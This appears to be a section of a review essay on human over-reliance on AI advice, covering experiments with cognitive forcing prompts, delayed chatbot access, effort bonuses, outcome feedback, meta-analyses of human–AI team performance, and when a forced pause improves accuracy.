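A language model often produces a plan and a long draft, which take more effort to check than a suggested ingredient. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with a plan and a draft from GPT-4o. Three of the plans contained a deliberate error, such as a missing step, and the drafts repeated it. Before giving their final verdict, some participants answered questions about what the plan assumed, some considered what would happen if an important step changed, some did both, and a control group did neither.

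People accepted faulty work least often after the questions about assumptions and most often after the "what if" exercise. The gap between those two groups was significant, but neither differed significantly from the control group. Participants rated the combination of both exercises most helpful even though it didn't detectably reduce over-reliance, so users' opinions are a poor guide to which prompt works.

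The result is harder to interpret because the paper's adjusted analysis contradicts its raw scores. In the raw scores, people gave more accurate feedback after the questions about assumptions than with no prompt, and they did worse on the faulty plans. The adjusted analysis shows the reverse of both findings. The researchers may have coded the outcome backwards in the adjusted analysis, in which case it would also favour the questions about assumptions over no prompt.

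Another approach is to delay access to the model. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) asked 393 people to make a civic decision from a set of documents, some of them unreliable, and to justify it in an essay. Participants had either 10 or 30 minutes and could use a chatbot during the first third of the task, throughout, during the last third, or never.

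With 10 minutes, people who had the chatbot from the start wrote better essays than people who started alone. With 30 minutes, they wrote worse essays and remembered less of the documents. The extra 20 minutes greatly helped people who started alone but did little for the others. Participants' ratings of their own critical thinking barely varied, so they probably couldn't have told which arrangement suited them.

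The researchers randomly assigned both access to the chatbot and the time available, so this is good evidence that the right moment for AI help depends on the deadline. However, they measured the quality of people's reasoning, not how often people followed wrong advice. The group that started alone included people who never got the chatbot, so the advantage of starting alone doesn't depend on getting AI help later.

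When people generate ideas, there's no single right answer to copy, so the risk is instead that everyone ends up with the model's ideas. In *Timing Matters*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 60 people for arguments to support a health claim, such as that urine doesn't soothe a jellyfish sting. Half could use GPT-4 immediately, and the other half had to write three ideas of their own first.

| | GPT-4 from the start | Own ideas first |
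|---|---|---|
| Overlap with GPT-4's ideas (similarity score) | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| Ideas submitted | 3.9 | 5.6 |
| Sense of ownership (out of 7) | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| Time taken (seconds) | 575 | 711 |

The difference in the number of ideas could be due to chance. The design partly explains the lower overlap, since people who had to write three ideas before seeing GPT-4's couldn't have copied those three. Each person's ideas were also no more varied when they started alone. The higher sense of ownership is more informative, because people in both groups could take as much from GPT-4 as they liked once they had access to it.

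Designers can also keep the exchange going but have the person supply the ideas. *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025) tested a version of the model that asked questions and left people to come up with the answers. They produced more diverse ideas but found it more work. When the model led or offered suggestions, people's ideas became more alike. A question gives people no answer to anchor on, so this design avoids one cause of over-reliance without making them work alone first.

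Showing sources doesn't require a pause either. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found in an experiment with 308 people that sources made them rely less on a model's wrong answers and more on its right ones. The forcing designs in the meal study did worse, because people followed less of the good advice as well as the bad. Sources give people a way to tell right answers from wrong ones, which a delay alone doesn't provide.

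### Paying people to work it out

*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* describes over-reliance as typically unintentional. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, argue that it can also be a rational response to how people earn their money. In their model, a person either accepts the AI's answer or works out her own. A right answer earns her $\gamma$, a wrong one costs her $\beta$, and working it out takes effort worth $\lambda$. If $P_{AI}$ and $P_H$ are the AI's and her own chances of being right, she does at least as well by accepting whenever

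$$P_{AI} \geq P_H - \frac{\lambda}{\gamma + \beta}$$

Suppose a person working alone would be right 80% of the time and the AI 70%. A right answer pays 6 pence, a wrong one costs nothing, and she would give up 1 penny to avoid the effort of working out the answer. Accepting the AI's answer earns her 4.2 pence on average. Working it out herself earns 4.8 pence, but this is worth only 3.8 to her after subtracting the effort. She should therefore accept the AI's answer, even though she knows the AI is less accurate than she is.

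She is acting sensibly from her own point of view, since she bears all the effort while her employer gets most of the benefit of a right answer. A bonus of $\lambda / P_H$, or 1.25 pence here, for each right answer she works out herself can correct this. The bonus then offsets her effort on average, so she does best by choosing whichever answer is more likely to be right.

Holstein and colleagues tested two bonuses with 180 people, who had five minutes to sort up to 30 distorted photographs into 16 categories. Participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence, then accepted the answer or moved to another screen to choose a category themselves. All three payment schemes had the same maximum payout.

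| | Standard pay | Flat bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for a right answer | 6p | 3p | 3p |
| Bonus for choosing it oneself | None | 3p on every image | 6p, only where the AI was less confident |
| Accepted the AI's answer | 51% | 13% | 20% |
| Chose for themselves but gave the AI's answer | 17% | 45% | 32% |
| Accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy where people usually beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
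| Images finished | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Both bonuses greatly reduced how often people were recorded as accepting the AI's answer, but much of that drop did not reflect less reliance on the AI. With the flat bonus, many people remembered the AI's answer, moved to the next screen and entered it there to collect the extra 3 pence. Some said so in their comments. Others may have reached the same answer on their own, and there is no way to tell the two groups apart from the figures.

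People also accepted the AI's answer less often on images where it is usually more accurate than they are. The rate fell from 73% to 30% with the flat bonus and to 52% with the targeted one. Accuracy on these images still rose, probably because people often entered the AI's answer anyway, so the lower acceptance rate may not be under-reliance.

The targeted bonus is the more promising design, since it pays for effort where a person is most likely to add something. But the evidence that it improved accuracy is weaker than the paper suggests. Holstein and colleagues report a significant gain, but it was only 0.09 standard deviations, and two groups of 60 people would differ by at least that much more than half the time by chance. On images where people usually beat the AI, the gain was about 7 points, or 0.25 standard deviations, but a difference at least that large would still occur by chance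 about one time in six.

People with the targeted bonus also worked more slowly. Multiplying accuracy by images finished gives roughly 15 correct answers per person, compared with 16 for standard pay and 17 for the flat bonus. An employer who cared only about output would have had no reason to offer the targeted bonus. An employer who knows which cases people handle better than the AI could also use selective automation and send people those cases without the AI's answer, so they have nothing to copy.

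### How human–AI pairs do on average

These remedies matter more if people are usually bad at combining AI's judgement with their own. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) tested this in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* by pooling 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together.

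Some experiments measured accuracy and others measured error or quality, so the researchers converted every result to Hedges' *g*. Hedges' *g* is the difference between two averages divided by how much individual scores typically vary, with a small correction for experiments with few participants. For example, if test scores typically vary by about 10 points, a *g* of −0.23 means that one group averages about 2.3 points lower than the other. Researchers usually call a *g* of 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.

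On average, human–AI pairs performed considerably better than people alone (*g* = +0.64), but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

The effect varied with the type of task: *g* was −0.27 when people had to choose from a fixed set of options and +0.19 when they created something open-ended, such as a text or an image. The gain for creative tasks could be chance, since it comes from only 34 results, but the difference was significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that this is because creative work includes routine parts that AI can fill in, while in most decision tasks the person and the AI both make the whole decision and the person then has to choose between the two answers.

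Whether the person or the AI was better alone mattered even more. Pairs had a *g* of +0.46 when the person was better and −0.54 when the AI was. In one set of experiments, people identified 81% of bird pictures correctly and the AI 73%, but together they reached 90%. With fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the same kind of AI scored 73%, and together they scored 69%. People who are good at a task are probably better at noticing when the AI is wrong. If so, synergy will become harder to achieve as AI overtakes people at more tasks.

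For *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier review. Human–AI pairs again did better than people alone (+0.53) but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (−0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of 1,955 results, since few experiments measured the AI alone. Results were better where people and AI handled different parts of a task, an arrangement that only three experiments in the earlier review had planned in advance. The researchers treat this as something to test in future experiments, because the experiments that divided the work may also have differed in other ways.

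### Telling people whether they were right

The poor average may partly reflect how researchers run their experiments. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025, later published in PNAS), Berger, Burton and colleagues reanalyzed the 74 papers behind the 2024 result. The typical experiment had one session, about 30 cases and no practice. Only 10 of the 74 papers gave any participants outcome feedback, so people in the others had little chance to learn when the AI was reliable.

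Berger and colleagues compared the results with and without feedback. The table gives *g* against the better party alone, with 95% credible intervals, which show the range where the true value probably lies:

| | No outcome feedback | Outcome feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All experiments | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | +0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) |
| Experiments where the AI explained its answers | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | +0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |

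Explanations without feedback were clearly associated with losses. Explanations with feedback tended towards synergy, but the interval includes zero. When the AI gave no explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

This pattern makes sense because an explanation can sound convincing whether or not the answer is right. Suppose an AI justifies some warnings by a growth's irregular edge and others by its unusual density. A radiologist who later sees the biopsy results can learn that the first reason usually signals cancer and the second usually doesn't. Without the results, both reasons may only make her trust the AI more.

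But no experiment in the set tested feedback by giving it to some participants and not others, so the comparison is between experiments that also differed in their tasks, participants and AI systems. If people were better than the AI in 70% of the results with feedback and 40% of those without, the 2024 averages of +0.46 and −0.54 would give the two groups a *g* of +0.16 and −0.14 even if feedback had no effect. That gap of 0.30 is nearly as large as the 0.34 that Berger and colleagues estimated for feedback.

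To check for this kind of problem, the researchers added the factors from the 2024 analysis to their model one at a time, and feedback was still associated with better results. This makes any single factor less likely to explain the whole pattern, but several factors together, or unrecorded differences, could still explain it. The most encouraging figure, +0.30, comes from only 24 results in at most ten papers.

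Three experiments were published in enough detail to track participants from case to case. Participants learned to agree more with an AI that outperformed them, but only when they had informative signals to learn from. The results for the amateur fact-checkers are consistent with this. They were overconfident despite getting feedback, and GPT-4o gave them a probability but no reasons.

A proper test would randomly assign some people to receive feedback and give everyone the same cases, AI and explanations. It should measure performance on later cases, because an average over the whole session includes mistakes people made before they had learned anything.

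Outcome feedback doesn't interrupt the decision, so it suits live work better than a forced pause, but it can be hard to get soon enough. A radiologist who clears a scan may not learn for years that she missed a tumour. Hospitals could let radiologists practise with the AI on old scans where the diagnosis is now certain.

### When a pause is worth its cost

A forced pause makes part of a real-time interaction sequential again. In the "answer first" design, the person records a provisional answer before seeing the AI's, as radiologists do in second reading, and may then be reluctant to change it. After seeing the AI's answer, the person may also still show correlation neglect, treating the two answers as more independent than they are.

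Some live work leaves no time for a pause. A 30-second wait would have made Copenhagen's cardiac-arrest alerts useless, since dispatchers without alerts recognised the arrest sooner than that on average. During a colonoscopy, the camera could move past a polyp before the wait ended. Even when there is time, people may dislike the pause enough to switch to a tool without one.

Buçinca and colleagues propose using forcing only where it is likely to improve the decision substantially. Their own results give a rough idea of where that might be. Forcing gained about 19 points when the AI was wrong and lost about 5 when it was right. If $e$ is the chance that the AI is wrong and these effects stay the same, a pause raises accuracy when

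$$19e > 5(1-e)$$

This is true when $e$ is above 5/24, or about 21%. At an error rate of 40%, a pause would gain 4.6 points on average, while at 10% it would lose 2.6. The threshold falls if accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one. If it does five times as much, a pause is worthwhile when the AI is wrong more than 5% of the time.

A system could therefore show most answers immediately and ask the person to think first only when the AI's stated confidence is low. This would avoid much of the delay and annoyance, but it would not protect against mistakes the AI makes with high confidence. People may also check confident answers less, as the fact-checkers did. Adding a pause before a few randomly chosen confident answers would help people catch some of these mistakes and estimate how common they are.
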